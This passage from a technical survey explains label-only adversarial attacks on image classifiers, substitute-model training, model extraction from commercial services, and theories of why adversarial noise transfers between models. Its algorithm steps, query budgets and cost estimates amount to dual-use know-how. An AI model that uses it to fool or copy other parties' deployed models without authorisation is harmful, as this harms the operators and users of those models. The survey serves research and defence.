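Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore reversed the usual search. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original. For an untargeted attack, the starting image can be random noise, and for a targeted attack it is any picture of the intended class. At each step the attacker tries a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the model still returns a wrong class, the attacker moves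 slightly closer to the original and checks again. The attacker undoes any move that restores the correct class. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways moves, about half of them should leave the image misclassified, so the attacker shortens the moves when fewer do and lengthens them when more do.

On ResNet-50, the final noise was smaller than the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack's. Reaching that size took about 1.2 million queries per image, whereas Carlini–Wagner needed 16,000 gradient calculations. An attacker who only wants the noise to be hard to see can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the search began with a picture of a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, people saw only a tiger cat, but the model still returned "Dalmatian".

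Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, pointed out that the Boundary Attack wastes its failed moves, although each failure reveals something about where the boundary lies. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. **Find the boundary.** The attacker blends the misclassified image with the original and queries the midpoint. The label shows which half of the line contains the boundary, and each further query halves the remaining gap.
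2. **Estimate its direction.** From this point, the attacker tries B small random moves u₁ to u_B and records φ = +1 if the model is still wrong and −1 if it is right. The average of φ·u points away from the boundary, into the region of wrong answers.
3. **Step away from it.** The attacker moves in that direction, halving the step until the model returns a wrong class, and then goes back to the first step.

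The average in step 2 resembles natural evolution strategies but uses only the sign of each difference in scores. It works only close to the boundary, because anywhere else all the answers are the same. Since the binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, one answer is usually a little more common than the other. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average answer from each φ. They began with 100 trial moves per estimate and used more as the search approached the original.

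In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet images, the median of the largest change to any pixel value after 1,000 queries was 0.057 for HopSkipJump and 0.262 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the medians were 0.007 and 0.030. Targeted attacks were much harder, and HopSkipJump still needed a median change of 0.091 after 20,000 queries, nearly three times the common budget of 8/255.

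### Label-only attacks in 2025 and 2026

The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) targets attacks that use scores. The paper justifies this focus by saying that such attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. That gap has mostly closed for untargeted attacks.

The improvement came from applying the insight behind the Square Attack to labels. RayS, an attack from 2020, searches only among patterns of plus and minus signs. For each pattern, it measures how strong the noise must be before the label changes, and it flips blocks of signs to bring that strength down. ADBA, a later attack, saves queries by comparing two patterns directly instead of measuring each one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, also improved the starting point. They compute the first pattern from the mix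 of coarse and fine detail in the image, which takes no queries, and choose blocks that follow the pattern. They tested all of these attacks on 200 ImageNet images against ResNet-50, with ε = 0.05:

| Untargeted, label-only attack | Success within 100 queries | Success within 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| RayS | 25.0% | 89.5% |
| ADBA | 49.5% | 93.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 66.0% | 97.5% |

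With the limit of 1,000 queries, successful runs of the new attack took a median of 36 queries and an average of 131. The Square Attack's median was lower, at 11, on the same architecture with the same budget. HopSkipJump's result looks worse here than in its original paper, where a median change of 0.057 after 1,000 queries implies that the attack should succeed on close to half of the images with changes of at most 0.05. Differences in images, weights or settings may explain this, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact gaps between them.

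Adversarial training was a considerably better defense than hiding the scores. On an ImageNet model trained this way, the two versions of Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 48.5% and 50.5% of images within 1,000 queries.

Targeted attacks still take many queries when the attacker sees only labels. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum to the search, so that each step also uses the direction of earlier ones, and draws the random trial moves on a coarse 56-by-56 grid. An attack counts as successful when the noise has a Euclidean length below about 16 on a 299-by-299 image, roughly the length of noise that changes every value by 8/255. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, the average length was 59 after 2,000 queries and dropped below 16 only after about 10,000. With HopSkipJump,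 the average was still 19.5 after 20,000 queries.

Larger models can also take more queries to fool. Against a version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned photographs, Xu and colleagues' untargeted attack succeeded on only 30.7% of ImageNet images after 10,000 queries, although using two substitute models raised this to 78.8%. Liu and colleagues reached 78.5% within 1,000 queries against a different CLIP model without a substitute. However, they allowed each value to change by up to 0.05, which can produce noise about 1.6 times as long as Xu's limit, and they used a different set of photographs.

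### What each restriction costs

Most of these experiments differ in several ways at once. Ilyas and colleagues isolated the effect of access by running targeted attacks on the same Inception v3 network with the same perturbation limit, ε = 0.05, while giving the attacker progressively less information. The last column uses the price they quote for one commercial service in 2018, $2.40 per thousand queries.

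| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Withholding scores raised the number of queries more than 200-fold but lowered the success rate by only nine percentage points. The label-only attack needed so many queries because Ilyas and colleagues had to build their own score. They added random noise to 50 copies of each trial image and counted how many the model still assigned to the intended class. One gradient estimate from 50 trial images therefore took 2,500 queries. Xu and colleagues reported about 10,000 queries for a targeted attack, which suggests that much of the increase came from the method rather than the missing scores. However, they used a different network and measured the noise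 by its Euclidean length.

An attacker without the weights can sometimes do at least as well as one who has them. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the Square Attack 50 times per image, with 20,000 queries each time, on a hardened MNIST model. They reduced its robust accuracy to 92.58%, while the best published attack using the weights had reached 93.33%. An attacker able to send a million queries about one handwritten digit could therefore exploit the model without its weights, though few operators would overlook that many queries.

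An operator can also round the scores it returns. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the probabilities to two decimal places, none of their gradient-estimation attacks succeeded on more than 28% of images. A tiny change to a few pixels rarely moves a probability by a hundredth, so most of the estimated slopes were zero. They kept the attacks' settings the same, however, and larger trial changes might have recovered some of the signal. Rounding also leaves the label intact, so an attacker can switch to a label-only attack. Rounding or hiding scores therefore can't force an attacker to use more queries than a label-only attack needs, which is now a few dozen for untargeted attacks on an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

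## Training a substitute model from the target's answers

Query attacks start over for each new image. An attacker can instead use one set of queries to train a substitute model that imitates the target. Because the attacker knows the substitute's weights, they can then use white-box methods on any number of images without further queries. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) gave the first practical demonstration against a remotely hosted deep network. They didn't know the network's weights or design and used only the labels it returned.

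### Growing a training set from a few images

A substitute needs labelled training images, and labelling tens of thousands by hand is expensive. Papernot and colleagues used the target's answers as labels, but they still had to choose which images to submit. Submitting every possible image is infeasible, since there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible 28-by-28 images even in pure black and white. Substitutes trained on random noise images failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the target's normal inputs. A digit classifier has to assign some digit to every noise image, but these answers reveal little about how it distinguishes a real 3 from a real 8.

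Their solution was to start with a few realistic images and create variations of them:

1. The attacker collects a small set of images, S₀, such as ten pictures of each digit, and picks a type of network that suits the task.
2. The attacker submits the images to the target and records the labels.
3. The attacker trains the substitute, F, from scratch on the labelled images.
4. The attacker makes one new image from each existing one, adds the new images to the set and returns to step 2.

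Step 4 uses the substitute's Jacobian, a table of how steeply each class score would rise or fall if each pixel value went up a little. For an image x, the attacker looks up the class O(x) that the target returned, takes the row of the table for that class, and moves every pixel by a fixed step λ according to the sign of its entry:

Sᵨ₊₁ = {x + λ·sign(J_F(x)[O(x)]) : x ∈ Sᵨ} ∪ Sᵨ

Here ρ counts the rounds, and λ was 0.1 in most tests. The step resembles the fast gradient sign method, but it is used to find informative training images. It moves an image in the direction in which the substitute's output changes fastest, and the target's label for the new image then confirms or corrects the substitute's prediction.

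With a positive λ, the substitute should assign the new image to the same class more confidently. After several such steps, many pixel values reach the limit of their valid range and can't move further. A refined version therefore reverses the sign of λ every few rounds. When the target was a deep network for digits, the substitute agreed with it on 89.3% of test images with this change, up from 78.0% without it.

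Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds and would become 102,400 after ten. To save queries, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for the first σ rounds and then made new images from only κ randomly chosen ones per round. Starting with n images, the total after ρ rounds is

n·2^σ + κ·(ρ − σ)

With n = 100, σ = 3, κ = 400 and ρ = 6, this gives 100·8 + 400·3 = 2,000 queries. Ten rounds instead of six take 3,600 queries. Using fewer queries lowered the agreement with the digit network from 89.3% to 82.9%, which was still better than the original method.

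### Tests on digits and traffic signs

MetaMind was an online service that automatically trained networks on images customers uploaded. The researchers uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and received access to a classifier that was 94.97% accurate and returned only labels. They trained two substitutes for six rounds each, one from MNIST test images and one from digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They then altered 10,000 test digits with the fast gradient sign method, using ε = 0.3, and sent them to MetaMind.

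| Starting images | Substitute's accuracy at the start | Substitute's accuracy after six rounds | Altered images that MetaMind's model misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST test digits | 24.86% | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 hand-drawn digits | 18.70% | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The hand-drawn digits show that the starting images need not come from the same collection as the target's training data. As the noise grew stronger, MetaMind's model labelled most images as 4s or 8s, and at ε = 0.25 it labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s.

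The researchers also attacked a network they had trained themselves to recognise 43 types of traffic sign. They started from 500 or 1,000 images, and the target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered images, again with ε = 0.3. They had rescaled the photographs by their standard deviation, so this ε does not represent the same change as it does for digits. The change was probably smaller on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

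In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) extended the method to other kinds of model, including logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They had Amazon and Google train digit classifiers from uploaded MNIST images, as MetaMind had done. Both classifiers were about 92% accurate. The table shows how often each misclassified digits altered with ε = 0.3.

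| Queries to train the substitute | Amazon, deep substitute | Amazon, linear substitute | Google, deep substitute | Google, linear substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These tests were partly blind, because the services chose the models and hid them from their customers. Google never disclosed what kind of model it used. But the researchers had set the task and supplied the training data, and the targets were models on their own accounts. The results show that an attacker does not need the target's weights, but they provide little evidence about a commercial model trained for a harder task on unknown data. The researchers informed all three companies and caused no damage.

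The targets were also easy to fool. According to Amazon's documentation, its service used logistic regression, which is linear, like the classifier of 3s and 7s that Goodfellow and colleagues had fooled almost every time. Deep networks were harder to fool. The companion paper altered digits using five kinds of model, with a budget of 0.25 for most of them, and a deep network misclassified at most 38.27% of the digits altered using any one model.

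Success depended heavily on the noise budget. Against a deep digit-recognition network that Papernot and colleagues trained locally, noise made with one substitute succeeded on 22.35% of images at ε = 0.25 and on 85.22% at ε = 0.5. A budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the 8/255 common for photographs. The success rates also include images that the targets misclassified without any noise, but these account for at most about 5 percentage points of the MetaMind result and 8 points of the others.

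### Why a poor copy can still serve

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a paper on designing and evaluating attacks that imitate a model, distinguishes a substitute's accuracy from its fidelity. Accuracy is the share of images that the substitute classifies correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target. If the target is wrong on 5 images out of 100, a substitute that gives the same answers on all 100 has an accuracy of 95% and a fidelity of 100%.

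A transfer attack depends on whether the substitute's gradient has the right signs, rather than directly on either measure, and it can work even if some signs are wrong. Suppose the target is linear with weights of equal size, and the substitute's gradient has the correct sign for 60% of the pixels. Then 60% of the changes move the target's score in the intended direction and 40% move it the other way, so the noise produces 20% of the shift that perfect signs would. On a 28-by-28 digit, this is still 5.6 times the typical shift from random noise of the same strength. On a 224-by-224 colour photograph, getting only 55% of the signs right would produce 39 times the random shift. An attacker can partly make up for wrong signs with stronger noise, which may be one reason the digit tests needed so much of it.

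Papernot and colleagues found that the signs of the substitute's gradient matched the target's more often as the rounds went on, mainly near the centre of the image, where the digits are.

According to *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on a defence against model stealing, substitutes trained this way are much less accurate than those from other attacks because they are meant to approximate the target's decision boundaries.

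In the traffic-sign test, two of the substitutes had the same architecture, but one started from 1,000 images and reached 71.42% accuracy, while the other started from 500 and reached 60.12%. Noise from the less accurate substitute fooled the target about as often or more often. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a substitute's accuracy is not strongly correlated with how well its noise transfers to the target.

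In their comparison of nine architectures on digits, however, more accurate substitutes generally produced noise that fooled the target more often, with a correlation of 0.88. The six substitutes with convolutional layers were 75% to 83% accurate, and their noise fooled the target on 61% to 76% of images at ε = 0.4. The three without such layers were 69% to 71% accurate, and their noise fooled it on only 43% to 54%. A substitute that is inaccurate for lack of data can apparently still be useful, but an unsuitable architecture harms both accuracy and transfer.

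Some kinds of model failed to imitate the target. When Papernot and colleagues trained support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, on a deep network's answers, they agreed with the network on only 12% of digits, while random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

### Copying models for larger tasks

Growing a training set with the Jacobian has worked only on small datasets, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). For larger tasks, an attacker can use model extraction, also called model stealing, which aims to reproduce the target's behaviour as a whole. Attackers usually do this to obtain a valuable model cheaply, but they can also use the copy as a substitute model for computing adversarial noise.

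In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) queried four target networks with ordinary photographs from public collections. For each target, they submitted 60,000 random photographs and trained a substitute to reproduce the probabilities the target returned. The photographs rarely had to show anything the target was trained to recognize. A bird classifier might give a picture of a sofa a 40% probability of being one kind of sparrow and 30% of being another. These probabilities reveal something about how the network responds to shapes and textures, even though they are useless as a description of the sofa. The table gives the results with photographs from ImageNet.

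| Task | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy | Substitute relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 75.4% | 96% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 68.0% | 89% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 66.5% | 89% |
| 5 stages of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 47.7% | 82% |

Only 1% of the bird species were among ImageNet's classes, so the substitute learned most of them from the target's answers to other pictures. But both the substitute and the target began as networks trained on ImageNet, which gave them much of the same knowledge. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, describes a later test in which the attack worked across different architectures as long as both models had started from pretrained networks. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) notes that the attack also assumes the service returns a complete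 list of probabilities for every query.

Less detailed answers give some protection. When the object classifier returned only labels, the substitute reached 76% to 84% of the accuracy it would otherwise have had. When the classifier rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, the substitute reached 99%. The same rounding had made most of Bhagoji and colleagues' gradient estimates fail, but a substitute learns from the answers to very different images, and rounding hardly changes those answers.

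Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that identifies facial characteristics. With $30 worth of queries, they trained substitutes that reached 76% to 82% of the service's performance. They had no independent test set, so they judged the substitutes against the service's answers, which they had checked by hand. The attack remains a standard choice in research, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two extraction methods.

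Much of the benefit of querying the target is that it labels the attacker's images. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) repeated the Knockoff Nets experiments and found that using the target's answers brought little benefit over having the true labels. Someone who already has labelled images for the same task can therefore train a comparable model without querying the target.

The choice of images matters more when the attacker has nothing resembling the training data. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that attackers generally can't obtain the target's training data and have to query with public photographs or generated images. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) measured how much accuracy a substitute loses when the query images differ from the training data. Their target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy. Querying it with CIFAR-100,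 a similar collection with different classes, produced a substitute with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits 37.2%.

Truong and colleagues trained a substitute for a house-number classifier to over 84% accuracy using only random noise images, although Papernot and colleagues had failed with noise on an apparently similar task. The difference may be that Truong and colleagues trained on the target's probabilities and not just its labels. Noise still seems to work only for simple tasks.

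Their own method uses a second network, the generator, to turn random numbers into query images. The generator learns to produce images on which the substitute and the target disagree most. The substitute then learns to match the target on these images, so the generator has to find new disagreements. Training the generator requires the slope of the disagreement with respect to the image, which depends partly on the target's hidden weights. The attacker therefore estimates the slope from score differences, much as in a query attack. Testing a single random direction per image was enough, even though this gives only a very rough estimate of the slope's direction. When the researchers reversed half of the estimates at random, the substitute's accuracy never rose above 20%.

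With this method, two million queries produced a house-number classifier with 95.2% accuracy, compared with the target's 96.2%. On CIFAR-10, 20 million queries gave 88.1% accuracy. *MAZE* (2020) describes a similar method, but Truong and colleagues could not reproduce its published results on CIFAR-10 and reached only 45.6%.

Training a substitute without data is expensive. At the $1 to $2 per thousand queries that Orekondy and colleagues quote, using 20 million queries to copy a classifier that sorts tiny pictures into ten classes would cost $20,000 to $40,000. The 60,000 queries for one of their own substitutes would cost $60 to $120.

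For an attacker who only wants to fool the target, training a substitute with even 60,000 queries saves queries only if there are many images to attack. The label-only attack by Liu and colleagues took an average of 131 queries per success on ResNet-50, so 60,000 queries would cover about 460 images without a substitute. Beyond that number, using a substitute takes fewer queries, provided that its noise transfers well. Orekondy's and Truong's groups judged their substitutes by accuracy, which does not establish that the noise transfers well.

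### Contract And Conquer and its guarantee

An ordinary transfer attack is not guaranteed to work on a given image. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov try to provide that guarantee by training a substitute for each image and correcting it after every failed attempt. They want a way to prove that a model is not robust, for example when a regulator requires robustness but the developer keeps the weights private.

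The attacker draws 10,000 images from a separate collection, picks the 299 closest to the image under attack, and queries the target for their labels. The attacker then trains a small substitute network, ResNet-18, on these and the image itself, computes noise on the substitute, and submits the altered image to the target. If the attack fails, the attacker adds the altered image to the training set with the target's label and retrains the substitute. The next attempt must stay within the original noise budget and close to the failed image. The permitted distance from the failed image is 0.99 times the distance between the last two attempts, so it shrinks by at least 1% per round.

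The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The attack on the substitute succeeds in every round, however small the search area has become.
- The substitute's gradients never exceed a fixed bound, γ.
- The substitute reproduces every label in its training set with a minimum margin, c, defined as half the gap between its highest score and the next.

After a failure, the substitute must classify the failed image as the target does, with a margin of at least c. The next altered image lies within a distance R of it, and over that distance no score can change by more than γ·R. Once γ·R falls below c, the substitute cannot give the next image a different class, which contradicts the first assumption. The attack must therefore have fooled the target before then. Since R is at most 0.99ᵏ·ε after k rounds, this happens at the latest when

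0.99ᵏ·ε·γ ≤ c

If the target resists every change within the budget, no adversarial example exists, so the attack on the substitute must eventually fail and the guarantee no longer applies. Chistyakova and Pautov say that an attacker can check in practice whether the attack on the substitute succeeds and whether the substitute fits its labels. They leave reducing the dependence on the first condition to future work.

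The bound may also be too loose to matter in their experiments. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3 with an average change of 0.004. If the substitute is equally fragile, the search area has to shrink from the starting budget of 0.125 to below 0.004, which takes about 340 rounds at 1% per round. The attack used about 490 queries per ImageNet image, including 300 for the initial training set. That left fewer than 200 queries, submitted in batches of ten, which allowed far fewer than 340 rounds. The repeated corrections and the generous budget, rather than the guarantee, probably explain the attack's success in the tests.

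When the target returned only labels, Contract And Conquer fooled ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B on all 100 test images. Most competing attacks did too, which is unsurprising for methods like HopSkipJump that start from an image the target already misclassifies. The size of the noise is a more informative comparison. On ResNet-50, the largest change to any value averaged 0.153 for Contract And Conquer, 0.180 for GeoDA (another label-only attack) and 0.361 for HopSkipJump. On ViT-B, the averages were 0.165, 0.190 and 0.563.

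Even the smallest of these averages is about five times the common budget of 8/255. The comparison also left out RayS and ADBA, two of the strongest label-only attacks. Liu and colleagues' attack, which uses no substitute, fooled ResNet-50 on nearly every image with changes of at most 0.05, usually in far fewer queries. The two papers used different test images and possibly different weights, but a gap this large suggests training a new substitute for every image is not yet an efficient way to fool an ordinary classifier.

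## Why noise made for one model fools another

A transfer attack works only if two separately trained models respond similarly to the same noise. A short calculation gives the condition under which they do, but it does not explain why so many pairs of models meet that condition. Researchers have proposed several explanations and tested them by changing the models or the training data.

### The first-order condition

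Let g_s be the gradient of the substitute's loss with respect to the pixels, and g_t the gradient of the target's loss. The attacker can compute only g_s, and adds the noise ε·sign(g_s) to the image. For small ε, the linear approximation behind the fast gradient sign method gives

L_t(x + ε·sign(g_s)) − L_t(x) ≈ ε·g_t·sign(g_s)

Take an image with only three values, and let g_t = (3, −1, 2), g_s = (1, 2, 1) and ε = 0.1. Every entry of g_s is positive, so the attacker raises all three values by 0.1. The target's loss rises by

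0.1 × (3 − 1 + 2) = 0.4

An attacker who knew g_t would lower the second value instead, and the loss would rise by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.6, the most the budget allows. The transferred noise therefore achieves two thirds of the maximum increase in loss.

The attacker uses only the signs of the substitute's gradient, so its size makes no difference here. A wrong sign reduces the effect more where the target's gradient is steep. If the substitute had given the wrong sign for the first value and the right signs for the other two, the loss would have changed by 0.1 × (−3 + 1 + 2) = 0. One wrong sign out of three can thus remove a third of the effect or all of it.

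The noise must also raise the loss enough to change the target's answer. If the target's gradient is small, noise can fail even when every sign matches that gradient. Noise with many wrong signs can still succeed if the gradient is large or the image is already close to another class.

### Aligned gradients and smoother substitutes

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out the same condition for a Euclidean budget. With noise of length ε along g_s, the target's loss rises by about

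ε·‖g_t‖·cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. White-box access would give ε·‖g_t‖, so the cosine is the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. In the three-value example it is only 0.33, because the Euclidean noise changes the second value most, and that is the one the substitute gets wrong.

The formula separates the size of the target's gradient from the alignment between the target's and substitute's gradients. Demontis and colleagues added a third quantity, which is how much the substitute's loss on a given image would vary if the attacker retrained the substitute on a different sample of the same kind of data. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker may be moving the image toward a peak in the loss that exists only in that one copy of the model.

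The researchers tested these ideas on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the target and the substitute on separate sets of 5,900 digits, and the attacker made no queries. They used six kinds of model, from linear classifiers to small neural networks, and trained a complex and a smoother version of each, mainly by penalising large weights to get the smoother one. Within each kind that they could attack directly, the smoother target had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. Smoother substitutes also produced noise that transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of their digits. When the gradients of the substitute and target were better aligned, the transferred noise kept more of the white-box effect. Tests on detectors of malicious Android apps gave largely the same results.

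An attacker needs more noise to fool a smooth substitute. Less noise can fool a complex substitute because the attacker quickly finds a nearby peak, but that peak may not exist in the target. Adversarial training is another way to make a network smoother, and attackers can use networks trained this way as substitutes.

Matching gradients can't fully explain why noise transfers between models. One target was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and has no useful gradient, because its answer depends on whether pixel values exceed fixed thresholds. Noise made for most of the other models still fooled it. In one tree, any value above 0.002 at a certain pixel led to the answer "8", and the noise had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On the Android apps, where the attacker could change only a few features of each app, the forests were much more robust.

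These models are very small by current standards, and Mamede and colleagues have since studied what predicts transfer among 60 deepfake detectors. An attacker also can't measure alignment in advance without the target's gradient. Above all, alignment describes what two models have in common but doesn't explain how it arose.

### Overlapping adversarial directions

Noise in many directions besides the gradient can fool a model. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many directions, all perpendicular to one another, would work for the same image. The squared cosines of the angles between such directions and the gradient add up to at most 1, so if each direction needs a cosine of at least α, there can be at most 1/α² of them. For example, if noise needs only 15% of the effect it would have along the gradient, up to 44 such directions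 can work.

They built such sets for networks trained on MNIST digits, using noise with a Euclidean length of up to 5, and then tested each direction on a second network.

| Average per image | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fooled the substitute | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fooled the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures that fooled the substitute | 99% | 80% |
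| Random mixtures that fooled the target | 89% | 63% |

A digit image has 784 values, so it can be changed in 784 perpendicular directions. Two networks with 44 unrelated bad directions each would share very few, so an overlap of about 25 means the networks had learned something in common. The overlap was much smaller for convolutional networks, which are closer to the models that attackers face in practice. The noise was also strong, since a length of 5 corresponds to changing every pixel by about 0.18, nearly six times the common limit of 8/255.

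Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. Moving from a digit in an adversarial direction, they reached the first model's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and a second model's boundary was only about 0.32 away. Noise that goes slightly past the first boundary will therefore usually cross the second too. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in directions towards digits of other classes. This suggests that the models had learned similar functions overall, rather than just sharing a few weak spots.

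Some noise transfers without a substitute model. The researchers averaged all the 3s and all the 7s in MNIST, then shifted each digit a distance of 4 towards the other class, along the difference between the two averages. This lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, but a convolutional network's only from 99.9% to 76%. People could still read the digits, though some showed a faint "ghost" of the other digit. Because the attack used no model, the weakness the models shared must have come at least partly from the data.

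However, noise may not transfer between two accurate but fragile models if they rely on different evidence. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier on the same 3s and 7s, and more than 60% of the noise transferred between them. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image to have opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s, so the product of the two pixels identified the class perfectly. The quadratic classifier relied on this product, but the linear one could not compute it. Both classifiers were still easy to fool, but the noise that fooled one no longer fooled the other.

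### Fragile features in the data

If shared weaknesses come from the data, photographs must contain evidence that models use and people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues set out to show that photographs do contain such evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019).

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so it tends to point to the correct class. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker adds the worst noise the budget allows. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is fragile, or "non-robust" in the paper's terms. Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.3 and the noise can lower it by 0.5. The feature normally helps the model, but under attack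 it averages −0.2 and tends to point to the wrong class.

Ordinary training optimizes a model only for accuracy, so the model can learn to rely on a faint pattern as readily as on an animal's ears if both predict the class equally well. Small changes to an image can reverse such faint patterns. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same ones, so noise that reverses them will fool both models.

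The best-known test of this idea used training images that all looked mislabelled:

1. The researchers took a training image, such as a dog, and chose another class for it, such as "cat".
2. They added a small adversarial perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the dog as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures in the usual way and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

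The new network classified ordinary photographs with good accuracy. It had never seen a visible cat labelled "cat", so it could have learned to recognise cats only from the noise. The researchers chose the new labels either at random or by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat". A network that looked only at visible shapes would do no better than chance with random labels, and worse with the fixed rule because it would call real dogs cats.

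In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove the fragile features. They started with a network hardened by adversarial training. For each training image, they took a different, randomly chosen image, adjusted it until it produced the same response in the hardened network's last internal layer as the original did, and gave it the original's label. Fresh networks trained on these images in the ordinary way were accurate and also fairly robust. When the researchers rebuilt the images with an ordinary network instead, the new networks were accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the new networks had a different architecture. This is evidence that vulnerability depends on the data as well as on the model or the training method.

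The replies questioned how much the experiments prove. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit fragile features, so a network trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say they showed only that fragile features are one cause of vulnerability. If noise transfers between models because of these features, Nakkiran's noise should transfer poorly.

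In another reply, Goh pointed out that the definition could count a feature as fragile if it mixed robust evidence, such as the shape of an ear, with a meaningless pattern that happens to affect the model's output. The noise would then change only the meaningless part. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their definition allows this, but answered that the mislabelled images rule it out as the full explanation. A network trained on meaningless patterns would not recognise real cats, which don't have those patterns.

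The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes from the experiments that fragile features are not just accidents of one training set, because they help predict the labels of new natural images. Gorton and Lewis suggest instead that the noise activates combinations of useful internal features that interfere with each other, and that the new network learns from these combinations. The experiment shows that the noise carries information about the class, but not whether that information comes from a pattern in the photographs or from how the first network stores its features.

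### Features that share the same space

Gorton and Lewis's interpretation relies on superposition, in which features share space inside a network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues used this idea to explain why noise transfers between models and tested it in small artificial networks (*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2026).

In this task, the input is a list of numbers divided into groups, one per class, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. The network must compress the list into fewer dimensions than there are classes before it calculates the class scores. With seven classes and two dimensions, each class is like an arrow on a sheet of paper. Seven arrows can't all be at right angles to one another, so raising the evidence for one class also changes the scores of others.

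Let W be the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k the arrows from which the network reads the scores of classes j and k. Under a Euclidean budget, the noise that best moves an input from class j to class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

This is the gradient of the gap between the two scores, so the formula expresses the first-order condition in terms of the network's internals. PGD found nearly the same noise as the formula, with an average cosine between 0.92 and 0.97. If a second network has the same arrows, but all rotated or mirrored together, the formula gives exactly the same noise. Only the angles between the arrows matter, so noise should transfer between networks in which those angles are similar.

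Stevinson and colleagues controlled the angles by varying the training data. Networks tend to arrange features so that those that often occur together interfere as little as possible. In one data set, neighbouring classes in a ring tended to occur together, which forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement. In another, classes occurred in pairs, which fixed only some of the angles. In the third, the inputs were independent and each network arrived at its own arrangement.

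| How the inputs occurred | Similarity of arrangements (six classes, two dimensions) | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring classes together | 0.92 | 98% |
| Classes in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Independently | 0.18 | 5% |

The toy networks were more than 95% accurate, so two networks can solve the same task well and still share almost no weaknesses. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, so the data alone were not enough to make these networks vulnerable.

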